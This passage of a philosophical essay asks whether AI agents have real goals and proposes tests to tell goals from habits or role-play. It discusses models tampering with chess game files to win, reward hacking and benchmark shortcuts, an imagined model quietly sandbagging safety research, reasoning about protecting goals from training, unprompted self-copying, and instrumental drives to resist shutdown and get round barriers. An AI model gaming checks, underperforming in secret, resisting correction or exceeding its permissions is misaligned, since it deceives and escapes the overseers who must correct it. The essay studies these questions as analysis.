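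GPT-5 mini may not have done anything wrong. Some comments in these experiments looked like a colleague's security review or a warning from the legal department, and a human programmer might also have stopped to reconsider. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation is still an open problem. A tester can make some progress by deciding beforehand which messages should change the agent's behavior and which shouldn't, and including some of each.

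An agent can also drift without outside pressure, when a subgoal displaces its main goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. Its first search gave her name, but it ran three more searches on the same film. In a team of agents, the agent checking answers kept rejecting ones that were already good enough, so the others kept revising them.

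Shen and colleagues trained a separate language model to watch an agent at work and step in when it strayed. The model stepped in about once per task and raised the agent's score by an average of 6.66 points across seven sets of questions. Without the training, the same model raised it by only 1.84 points. The gain doesn't prove that the agent had lost its goal, because a well-timed hint would also help an agent that still had the goal but had run out of ideas.

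*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 77 long computer tasks and found similar weaknesses. The models had trouble reasoning about the next step, keeping up productive work, and turning partial solutions into finished ones.

### Winning at chess by changing the board

The agents described so far mostly fell short of their goals or lost sight of them, but an agent might also pursue its goal by means nobody wanted. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a powerful chess engine. The models played by running commands on a computer, which also gave them access to the game's files. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing better. For example, a model could rewrite the record of the board to give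 itself a winning position.

OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 tampered with the game without being given a hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason at length in the same way, did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work.

AlphaZero could not have tampered with the game because it can only choose moves, so its record isn't evidence that it would refuse to tamper if it could. The models in the chess experiment could do more than choose moves, and those that tampered found a method that wasn't in their instructions.

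A model that edits a file to rewrite the board hasn't achieved the goal of beating the engine at chess. Someone who asks for a win at chess normally wants a game played by the rules, just as someone who wants a tree to hide a statue doesn't want a bonsai. Rewriting the board fits the wording of the request but misses most of its purpose.

The goal "make the computer report a win" fits better. A model might plausibly acquire this goal during training. Developers train reasoning models on many math and programming problems, and a program checks the answers. A model can usually satisfy the checker only by solving the problem, so the two occur together, much like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

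This is harder to fix than the CoinRun failure because the reward itself is flawed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. The CoinRun reward was correct, so the developers could move the coin during training and use the same reward to teach the agent to reach it. But a checker that a model can fool gives full reward for fooling it, so adding more of the odd cases to training would teach the model to cheat. Regret-based training would teach it faster because it would search for those cases.

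A model that tries to satisfy a checker could have a general goal or a habit. If it's a habit, the model has learned a few tricks, such as editing a file that holds the result, and uses them when the situation looks familiar. A model with a general goal should look for new ways to get a good report when those tricks fail. The chess results don't show which of these is happening, because training data includes a lot of text about hacking, and a model that rewrites a game file may be applying a familiar trick to chess.

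Another, more innocent explanation is that a model with access to a computer's files and an opponent it can't beat may take the task to be a hacking puzzle that the user wants it to solve. Its goal would then be to do what the user wants, but it would be wrong about what that is.

A few changes to the experiment could help to distinguish these explanations:

- Say plainly that only a game played by the rules counts. A model that had misread the task should stop tampering.
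- Protect the game files but leave some unfamiliar way to get a false report of a win. A model with a few tricks should fail to find it, while one with a general goal of satisfying the checker should keep looking.
- Replace the engine with a weak opponent and break the program that reports the result, so that the model can win a real game without getting credit for it. A model that wanted to win should still play well. One that wanted the report should lose interest in the game, or start trying to repair the program.

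The last change resembles outcome devaluation because it leaves the chess unchanged but makes playing well worthless to an agent that only wants the report. All three changes would need to be tested over many runs, and the tester should make sure the model has noticed each one.

### Cheating by example

Agents have cheated on many tests besides chess. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites work showing that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that existing evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. Agents doing real work have also sometimes gone beyond the task they were given.

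An agent might also cheat because it has seen another agent do so. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested as investors went wrong mainly when they saw an example of going wrong, and an example of cheating could have the same effect. A tester could check for imitation by showing agents a cheat that fails while making a different one that works available. Agents that wanted a good report should switch to the working cheat, while imitators should repeat the failed one.

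### Paid work of many kinds

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a far wider range of work than chess or mazes. They gave the agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, but this result is no guide to what newer agents can do.

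A high score on the index would be hard to explain by a large stock of fixed procedures. Real projects differ in their materials and what the client will accept, so an agent that finishes many of them must be choosing at least some of its methods as it works. The score also depends on how the finished work compares with a professional's, so an agent can't pass just by writing "success" to a file, though it could still learn to produce work that looks better than it is.

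The index measures breadth of ability, though, so even a score of 100% wouldn't be evidence of a general goal. The agent gets a new assignment each time, and nobody deliberately takes away the method it would normally use. A tester could do that by running the same project twice, the second time without the software the agent relied on in the first. The second run would show whether the agent found another tool, wrote its own, asked the client for help, or handed in an empty file and called the job finished.

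## Whether current AI systems have goals in a real sense

An agent that writes its own tool when someone takes away its usual software is trying to finish the client's project. But the project was the client's idea, and tomorrow the agent may work just as hard for the client's competitor. It may not matter to the agent if both of them reject the work. People who argue about whether such a system really has goals are often arguing about different claims:

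- Flexible pursuit: the system pursues a goal that someone gives it, and finds other means when the usual ones fail.
- Carried goals: the system takes goals of its own from one task to the next, whoever sets the task.
- Stakes: it matters to the system itself whether it gets what it is aiming for.

One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. A frog surrounded by motionless flies has its life at stake, but it has no other way to eat. Jebari and Lundborg's Iron Ore AI would pursue its goal of making pig iron in every situation, though nothing in the example suggests it would suffer if the ore ran out.

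A goal can be a system's own even if the system didn't choose it. Rabbits don't choose to be hungry, but finding food is still their own goal. The claim that a system carries a goal depends on whether the goal remains when the instructions change.

### Drives and targets

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the debate goes wrong because we use "goal" for two different things. He says that evolved creatures have drives that stay the same in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to stay alive, while machines have "myopic, narrow, circumscribed, context-dependent targets" with no desire behind them. A language model, he says, will never do anything unless someone prompts it.

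This contrast combines all three claims. "Narrow" counts against flexible pursuit, "context-dependent" counts against goals carried from one context to another, and the lack of an urge to stay alive counts against having anything at stake. The agent that buys cinema tickets fits only part of this description. Its target depends on what its user wants that evening, and it may have nothing to lose, but it isn't narrow if it can try another cinema, another website or a phone call when the first site is down.

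A chatbot's inactivity between prompts is better evidence that it lacks goals of its own. A sheepdog waits for a whistle before it rounds up sheep, but it will eventually look for food without one. But a chatbot's program runs only when text arrives, so it would be inactive between prompts even if it had goals. A fairer test would be to leave a language-model agent running for a week with its tools but no task, and see whether it keeps returning to the same project.

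### Tame machines and feral ones

Boudry bases his view of drives on evolution. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition between AI systems amounts to natural selection and will make them selfish. They accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. But dog breeding meets those conditions too, and people have bred dogs to be obedient. They think selection reliably produces selfishness only when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

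In a 2026 article in *PNAS*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but argued that AI development is gradually moving towards the second. Their examples included the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants. He published a shorter version of his criticisms in *PNAS*.

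In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that controlled breeding can also go wrong, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and testing may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this behaviour isn't yet a result of evolution.

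Their reply is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't establish whether the systems have drives. A program with no urge to survive might still copy itself to another computer because that helps with the task its user set, and it could do a lot of damage that way.

Boudry says that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. This leaves out training, which rewards results without specifying what the system should aim at and, on Butlin's account, can give it goals. Boudry also points out that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose moves, so we would expect no trouble from it even if it wanted dominance.

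### Uses that nobody could list

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello gives a different reason for thinking that animals are special. Evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet, so some organisms work as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor their progress. He distinguishes four types of agency among our ancestors. Early vertebrates had the simplest, which he calls goal-directed agency. Intentional agency came with the first mammals, rational agency with the first apes, and shared agency with the first humans.

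Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that people who want to make AI more human-like could learn from this sequence. This advice is compatible with artificial agents already having a simpler kind of goal. A language-model agent acts, looks at the result and acts again, but it differs from an animal in where the control lies. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a split between a model that predicts text and the software around it that turns the text into actions. The split makes such systems easier to build and govern, but it can also make them oversensitive and create bottlenecks.

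*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that organisms, unlike algorithms, can use objects in ways that nobody could list in advance. A brick, for example, can hold a door open, crack a nut or weigh down a tarpaulin, and nobody could list all its other possible uses. If this argument is right, no program could pass the open-endedness test.

The argument works well against the table agent and AlphaZero, whose options are fixed. It is less convincing against a program that writes sentences or code, because such a program can describe any use of a brick that a person can, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Only testing can show whether it will come up with a good use when a task requires one.

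A defender could reply that a language model has read about more uses for bricks than any person has, so it is only consulting a very long list that people wrote. That objection is fair for many impressive demonstrations, including the models that won at chess by editing the game's files. Testers could meet it by writing a new program whose manual describes one function, and giving it an undocumented side effect that happens to solve the agent's problem. An agent that regularly found and used such side effects would be doing what Roli and colleagues say algorithms can't do.

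### Agency by degrees

Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a yes-or-no answer by placing systems on five dimensions:

| Dimension | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states and keeps to them when disturbed | Chooses actions by working out what their outcomes are worth |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without a prompt | Relies on learning and acquires new goals |
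| Efficacy | Acts on a virtual world, or acts while a person supervises and corrects it | Acts on the physical world without help |
| Planning | Has learned that a step can pay off later | Carries out coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs that it can combine and revise | Reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

A chess engine has some goal-directedness, because it can help to think of it as trying to capture a queen. A program that learned a video game by reinforcement learning also has some autonomy and planning, because it acts without prompting and has learned to give up small rewards for larger ones later. Dung judged that ChatGPT lacked even minimal autonomy and efficacy, because it waited for prompts and produced only text. Those reasons don't apply to newer language-model agents, which can send an email instead of just drafting it and can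 continue from one step to the next without a new prompt.

On Dung's account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. A game-playing system can score higher than a chatbot on autonomy but lower on another dimension, in which case neither is more of an agent than the other.

The lowest level of goal-directedness may be too easy to reach. Dung says we can best predict a basic language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But he denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. The basic model doesn't seem to do so either. If it had the goal of accurate prediction, we might expect it to steer a conversation towards something easy to predict, such as the alphabet. Without evidence of that, accurate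 prediction looks like its design objective and not a goal of its own.

Chai and Railton use a similar profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. Even a sponge larva counts as an agent, though it ranks low on this profile. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds somewhere to settle on a reef. They also count a robot vacuum that maps the room and switches itself on when it detects enough dust. Unlike a vacuum that turns at random, it responds to dirt.

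Boudry could accept all these scores and still deny that machines have drives, since a system can be excellent at planning without keeping any goal from one plan to the next. The profiles are mostly useful for judging whether a system pursues goals flexibly.

Boudry also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up briefly, do one job and disappear, so there is no lasting, unified thing to have a goal. Chai and Railton agree that AI agents lack a unified self, but reply that companies lack one too. A company can still pursue a goal for a century, outlive everyone who works for it, and pay a fine for breaking the law. So a system made of short-lived parts can have a goal as long as something keeps the parts working toward it. In a company that might be a charter or a manager, and in an AI system it might be a file of instructions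 that every model reads.

### Is it enough that the interpretation works?

Interpretationists such as Dennett credit a system with desires whenever doing so makes good sense of its behaviour, even if it has neither the right biology nor a special inner feeling.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to simulated characters run by language models. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character stored sentences about what had happened in its memory, and it used its goals to decide whether to pay attention to something new. Interpreting it as wanting to hold a party explains much of what it did.

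But we would expect the character to stop planning the party if someone deleted it from the character's description and memory. The example is evidence of flexible pursuit, but almost no evidence of carried goals. We can test for carried goals in a similar way, by removing every instruction that mentions the goal, replacing the software around the model, and checking whether the same model still pursues the goal.

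Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, say the crucial question for a chatbot is whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. *The Embodied Hijack* also focuses on stability, but argues for scepticism. It says that interpreting animals works so well because their bodies continuously maintain themselves, which keeps their behaviour regular. Without an equally stable basis for behaviour, predictions that rely on interpretation become fragile.

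Both sides therefore need to know how stable the behaviour is, which people can measure. A body is one source of stability, but there may be others. A model's weights, for example, stay exactly the same from one conversation to the next, while a brain changes.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, has defended talk of AI systems' motivations as useful and predictive. Boudry replies that this wrongly assumes there is no other way to make sense of the systems' behaviour. He is right that a useful description may have rivals, but a rival must also help predict the behaviour. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise a similar problem for the idea that a language model only passes on information, as a printing press does. They defend the idea up to a point, since even a new sentence can inherit its meaning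 from text that people wrote. But they argue that models' apparent ability to refer to new things is much harder to explain without attributing beliefs and desires to the models themselves.

### Goals and characters

Boudry's rival explanation is that a language model continues stories. People wrote its training text, and people lie, threaten and fall in love, so the model produces lies when a lie would fit the story. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who says that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what such an AI would say.

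Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use "role-play" in many different and possibly contradictory ways to explain language models' behaviour, and they classify existing accounts of deception. The differences matter because saying that a model is playing a villain might mean that it has no goals, that it has a goal of continuing the text convincingly, or that the villain has goals and the model doesn't.

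If a model behaves badly because it is playing a role, like an actor playing a thief, the behaviour should depend on the story and stop when the story ends. Testers could check this by giving the model the same opportunity to steal money in a thriller, a dull accounting job and an office comedy. If it stole only in the thriller, it would probably be playing a role.

Calling something a role doesn't make it harmless. If an actor playing a thief had a real gun and real access to a bank, we would want to know what the thief in the script was planning.

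The distinction is also harder to draw for the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be, because the assistant appears in nearly every conversation rather than in a single story. If it reliably avoids harming people in every kind of task, then avoiding harm is a carried goal for the purposes of prediction, whether we attribute the goal to the model or to the character. This holds even if Chai and Railton are right that chatbots only simulate traits such as supportiveness in a shallow way. If the goal disappeared when the character changed, that would count against calling it a carried goal.

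### Preferences that turn up again

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most current AI systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals across interactions. Even systems with added memory mostly store it outside the model.

A system can have consistent preferences without pursuing a long-term project. A man who has lost his memory won't resume the letter he was writing yesterday, but he may still ask for marmalade every morning. Daily Nous (2025), a news site for philosophers, quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which describes tests for such preferences. Across several kinds of experiment, Claude avoided activities that could contribute to real harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations.

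We expect more from a goal than consistent choices. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the quality of models' work depended on signs of harm in the task but not on the outcomes the models had said they preferred. So avoiding harm looks like a better candidate for a real goal than, say, a stated preference for one policy over another.

### If a model held back

A goal that a model carries from task to task would be easier to see if it interfered with the task. Suppose a company gives a model coding tasks of equal difficulty, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model does noticeably worse on the safety tasks without saying so. In one task it abandons a solution that worked, and in another it invents an obstacle.

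The tasks are equally hard, so lack of ability wouldn't explain the gap. Some of the work, such as teaching a model to evade the software that monitors it, might trouble a person too.

One explanation is that the model has a goal of preventing certain research. That would explain why it uses different means in different tasks, and why it doesn't announce what it is doing. Another is a habit of half-hearted work, which training has attached to words that often appear in troubling requests. It could also be imitating a character, the reluctant employee who disapproves of a project and drags his feet. The same tasks with a few changes might tell these apart:

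| Change to the task | If it is a goal | If it is a habit | If it is a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another team has already published the result | Works normally, because holding back prevents nothing | Still does worse | Could go either way |
| The task avoids the usual words, but the model can work out its purpose | Still does worse | Works normally | Could go either way |
| The instructions ask it to play a keen young researcher | Still does worse | Still does worse | Works normally |

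Publishing the result in advance is a form of outcome devaluation, so testers would need to check that the model had read about the result and believed it.

It would also help to know how regular the failures are. Suppose two agents each have £100 a week to spend on food for a shelter. A steady agent always spends £70, and an erratic agent spends £70 one week and £130 the next. Statisticians divide the average squared error into two parts:

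average squared error = bias² + variance

Both agents have an average squared error of 900. For the steady agent it is all bias, (−30)² = 900. For the erratic agent the bias is 0 and the variance is 900. A rival goal, such as saving money, should produce the steady kind of failure. A muddled agent with no rival goal is more likely to produce the erratic kind. (A steady failure isn't proof, since an agent that had misread the budget as £70 would behave in the same way.)

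The imagined model does worse on safety tasks on average, and a gap in one direction looks more like bias than confusion. But average scores alone wouldn't show whether it did slightly worse on every safety task or worked normally on most and gave up completely on a few. The second pattern would be a reason for testers to look closely at what those few tasks had in common.

Without such trials, a goal would explain the varied means and the concealment somewhat better than a habit would, but not clearly better than a character would. A character such as a reluctant employee would also vary his excuses and keep quiet about his reasons.

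### Reasoning about later training

A carried goal could also show up in what a model writes while it reasons. For example, a model might occasionally consider, without prompting, how its actions during training will shape future models, and seem to be protecting goals it believes its developers want. The same reasoning could also lead a model to preserve bad goals.

A goal explains this connection better than a habit tied to one task does. An agent that wants a certain long-term result has a reason to care what later models will be like, but a model that had only learned how to earn a high score on a coding problem would have no reason to think about its successors.

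Imitating a character would also explain this reasoning. Much research and fiction describes AI systems that try to protect their goals from training, and the model may be continuing that kind of text. The reasoning appears only occasionally, which fits imitation slightly better than a firmly held goal, since we would expect such a goal to show up whenever it was relevant. A useful test would be to tell the model, credibly, that nobody will use the current exercise for training. If its actions changed as well as its commentary, that would suggest the reasoning affects what it does.

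The goals seem to have come from the developers, but that isn't a reason to doubt that the AI system has them. People can want to be honest even though most of them got that wish from someone else.

### Something to lose

Boudry's best argument is that a language model doesn't gain from deception the way a moth with deceptive wing markings does. The moth has no idea that it is deceiving anyone, but the deception serves an interest, because the moth's genes spread if predators fall for it. Once a company has released a language model, Boudry says, the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

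This doesn't fit well with his reply to Müller and colleagues, where he argues that deception has bad consequences for a model's "fitness" because companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later ones. If so, later models do depend on how earlier ones behave. He could reply that this is breeding, and that nobody thinks a poodle has an interest in being fluffy just because its breeder likes fluffy dogs. That seems right, but it means feedback from behaviour to reproduction isn't enough for having a stake.

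An animal doesn't need to be able to reproduce to have something at stake, either. Mules are nearly always sterile, so what a mule does rarely affects how many descendants it has, but a hungry mule can still lose its comfort and its life. Natural selection helps explain how animals came to have such stakes.

A language-model agent doesn't obviously have either. Its owner can stop it, copy it and restart it a month later from the same state. Chai and Railton suggest that AI agents will share with people a basic concern for the freedom, security and resources they need to pursue their goals. But such a concern is an instrumental subgoal. An agent that guards its computer only to finish a report has no reason to guard it once the report is done, whereas the mule still wants to live after it has delivered its load.

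Dung also doubts that minimal goals give a system interests that matter morally, because having such goals doesn't show that the interests matter to the system. He considers the proposal that a being's interests could matter morally if it reflects on what it wants and endorses it. A chatbot can easily write that it has thought about its values and stands by them, but we shouldn't put much weight on such a statement, since models' stated preferences have been a poor guide to how hard they work. Many philosophers think the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences is what matters. Chai and Railton see little reason to believe that existing AI agents have experiences, though they add that very little is known about what produces experiences.

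### Verdicts

The answer depends on both the claim and the type of system:

| System | Flexible pursuit | Carried goals | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game player, such as AlphaZero | Yes, but only inside the game | No, since it has no other tasks to carry a goal into | No |
| Chatbot | Partly, since its only means is what it writes | Some stable preferences, such as avoiding harm, which may belong to a trained character | No good evidence |
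| Language-model agent | Yes, across many kinds of task, though not reliably | Possibly some, such as avoiding harm, though a habit or a character could also explain them | No good evidence, and guarding itself could be a subgoal |

Boudry's claims about stakes are well supported, and so are the claims Dung and Chai and Railton make about flexible pursuit. The conclusion about carried goals in language-model agents is the most likely to change, because the relevant experiments cost little compared with training a model. If an agent held back on safety research even when the instructions cast it as a keen young researcher, but worked normally once someone else had published the result, it would be hard to call its behaviour a habit or a role.

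## What changes when a goal can be met in many ways

If we decide that an agent has a general goal, rather than a habit or a role, we can often predict the result it will bring about without knowing how it will do so. With a task-specific objective, we can predict the agent's movements but have to work out for ourselves where they will lead.

### Predicting results and predicting movements

Suppose a robot waters the tomatoes on a balcony. Every morning at eight it fills a can at the outside tap and pours a litre into each pot. It might have the general goal of keeping the soil moist, or only the task-specific objective of going through this routine. On an ordinary morning both descriptions fit, but they lead to different predictions when something changes:

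| What changed | If it wants moist soil | If it has only the routine |
|---|---|---|
| It rained all night | The soil will be moist. The robot may do nothing, or it may drain some of the pots | The robot will pour a litre into each pot, and the roots may rot |
| The tap is broken | The soil will be moist. The robot may use the bath, melt some ice or ask a neighbour | The robot will tip an empty can over each pot, and the soil will dry out |

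In the middle column, we know about the soil but have to guess what the robot will do. In the last column, we know exactly what the robot will do, but we need to know about the weather and the tap to predict what will happen to the tomatoes.

In the grid example, someone who knows that the planner wants the food can name the square where it will stop. But if the food is in the opposite corner of a ten by ten grid and the planner picks a shortest route at random, that person has a 1 in 48,620 chance of guessing the route. Anyone can list the one-route agent's moves without seeing the grid, but can't tell whether those moves end at the food or at an obstacle.

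We can predict a result from an agent's goal only if the agent is good enough at reaching it. A robot that wants moist soil but can't open the bathroom door may leave the tomatoes dry. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a more intelligent agent will be more resourceful in pursuing its goal, which makes the result easier to predict. That resourcefulness also makes its means harder to predict, because it may think of plans that would never occur to us.

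We also have to know what the goal is. Bostrom suggests that we could rely on what the designers intended, if we can assume they succeeded. That is a big assumption, since the CoinRun agent ran past the coin its designers meant it to collect. He also suggests that we might predict some of what an agent will want without knowing its goal, because some things are useful for almost any goal.

### Resources, survival and the chess robot

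A general goal combined with a new belief can produce a new instrumental subgoal. If the watering robot wants moist soil and learns that the cat keeps knocking over the pots, it has a reason to keep the cat off the balcony, even though nobody gave it any instructions about cats. A robot with only the watering routine could learn the same fact and have no reason to act on it.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that this process would make even a chess-playing robot dangerous if it were intelligent enough:

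1. An intelligent system takes the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off.
3. A better algorithm would improve every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. If its makers put up a barrier to prevent this, the barrier is just another problem to solve.
4. If its goal changed, its future self would work for something else, so it has a reason to protect its goal.
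5. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire more of them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

The argument applies to a robot that wants to keep playing and winning games, but not to AlphaZero if, as Jebari and Lundborg think, AlphaZero wants only a winning position in the current game. Step 3 also assumes that the robot would pass the open-endedness test, because getting around a barrier requires means that its makers didn't provide.

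Bostrom calls the general version of this claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return helps most people achieve most of their goals by keeping them out of trouble, but hardly anyone has a drive to do it.

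Bostrom also notes exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need any one copy to survive, as long as another copy will carry on with the same goal. Greater intelligence isn't always worth having either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

### Useful to have, but not worth getting

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources, because that would delay the delivery.

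To see how much of the thesis holds, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would tend to favour. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. There is a bias towards keeping the same desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance or allow more choices later. In a particular decision, the bias towards having more choices later can also favour survival, since an agent that has been switched off has no more choices to make.

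The distinction between being useful and being worth pursuing is convincing. The calculation is less helpful for judging real systems, because nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. Developers train systems on particular tasks, and users then ask for particular things. Examining what it would take to achieve the goal in question is more informative.

Ngo argues that an agent has a reason to seek power only if its goals are large enough to benefit from it, and that even very intelligent systems may have small goals. For example, an agent trying to buy a cinema ticket for this evening would gain little from a second data centre. But Bostrom argues that even the goal "make 32 paperclips" could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources, because it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded and could always build another machine to recount the paperclips.

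His reply assumes, as he says himself, that the agent loses nothing relevant by using the extra resources. Suppose the agent values success at 1 and is 99% sure that it has 32 good paperclips. Counting again would make it 99.9% sure, so the recount is worth 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009. If the agent values the electricity or time needed for a recount at 0.01, it stops. If it places no value on them, it recounts, and the next recount is worth at most 0.001.

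A small goal therefore protects much better when the agent also cares about what it uses up. Another way to limit the goal is to ask for only 95% confidence that it has been met. In a 2014 article for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, John Danaher reports Bostrom's answer that the agent might still reach 95% in some way that no person would choose. That is possible, but an agent that is already 99% sure doesn't need to do anything more to meet the goal.

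### The wolf and the iron ore

A subgoal of survival is easy to confuse with a habit of avoiding danger. The program in Tegmark's sheep-saving game learns to avoid a wolf, and Tegmark thinks it comes to want to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg think the program only memorises moves, and in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* they deny that it even wants to save sheep.

We could distinguish these explanations by changing the maze. The first change below is a fair test only if the program has had a chance to learn that bears are deadly.

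| Change to the maze | It has memorised moves | It wants to save sheep | It wants to stay alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bear replaces the wolf and waits somewhere new | Makes the usual moves, even into the bear | Avoids the bear | Avoids the bear |
| The last sheep can escape only while the wolf is eating the character | Makes the usual moves | Lets the wolf catch it | Runs away |

The program in the middle avoids predators only while doing so helps the sheep. We would expect this of an instrumental subgoal, and Tegmark's argument requires no more than this. Jebari and Lundborg's description seems right for a program that has practised in a single maze, but less so for one that has practised in thousands of different mazes, because no single sequence of moves would work in all of them.

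Jebari and Lundborg's iron-producing machine, Iron Ore AI, keeps the same goal, but each new belief gives it something else to do. Once it learns that there is ore under towns, it wants to remove the towns. When it then learns that people resent being forced to move, it plans ways to stop them from interfering.

The machine does not have a goal of harming the people. Its instruction, "produce pig iron from iron ore", doesn't mention towns, so a person reading it might not think of them.

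The instruction doesn't mention an amount or a date either. An order for ten tonnes by Friday would give the machine much less reason to clear a town, because buying ore would be quicker. Jebari and Lundborg compare the machine to a dog, which they regard as a very general agent limited only by its low intelligence. The comparison works for the breadth of the goal, since a hungry dog may find new ways to get food when it learns something new. It doesn't work for the size of the goal, because the dog stops when it is full.

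### Getting what you asked for

When a goal can be met in many ways, the person who set it won't have thought of them all, and will dislike some of them. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI system satisfies a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. Danaher explains Bostrom's best-known example, in which programmers tell a superintelligent system to make people smile. They imagine it telling jokes, but the system finds it more efficient to paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile.

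If the programmers then forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each correction removes one bad method, but the goal still allows others.

Why should an agent choose one of the bad methods? It needn't, if they are rare or difficult. The danger is that they are often easier, because they leave out something the author cared about and forgot to mention. Suppose each unwanted method has a 1% chance of being easier than the best acceptable one, and that these chances are independent. With *m* unwanted methods, the chance that at least one of them is easier is

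1 − 0.99^*m*

This comes to about 10% for 10 unwanted methods and 63% for 100. The calculation treats methods as independent, which real methods aren't, and ignores that an agent has to discover a method before it can use it. But it shows why an agent that searches more widely can get better at meeting its stated goal and still produce results its author likes less.

Christof Wolf-Brenner makes two objections to Bostrom's idea in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*. The first is that the fault lies with the vague request. If a vegetarian asks for a sandwich without mentioning his diet, we shouldn't blame the person who brings him ham and cheese. This is a fair point about blame, but the vegetarian still gets a sandwich he can't eat. Someone who delegates a task needs to know how likely a bad result is, whoever is at fault.

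Wolf-Brenner's other objection is that people use AI systems largely because they find solutions nobody has thought of, and nobody can intend a particular solution they haven't thought of. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, its 37th move in the second game surprised even its developers. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. If any method the designers didn't intend counts as a perverse instantiation, then so does this move, which is one of AlphaGo's most admired.

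Checking every method in advance isn't practical either. Wolf-Brenner imagines a mouse in a maze, where the mouse has three possible actions and can take up to ten in a row. That allows 3 + 3² + ... + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 different sequences. In a real experiment, programs playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world learned to get over their opponents' walls by riding on top of crates, a method their developers had not expected.

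Wolf-Brenner suggests distinguishing "unintended" from "unanticipated", which seems to solve most of the problem. AlphaGo's designers hadn't anticipated its move but had no objection once they saw it. Bostrom did anticipate the paralysed faces, and they are still unacceptable. A method is perverse if the person who set the goal would reject it on learning about it, whether or not it surprises them. In such cases, as with Fara's fish, the request is less specific than what the person wanted.

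### Asking for a method or for an outcome

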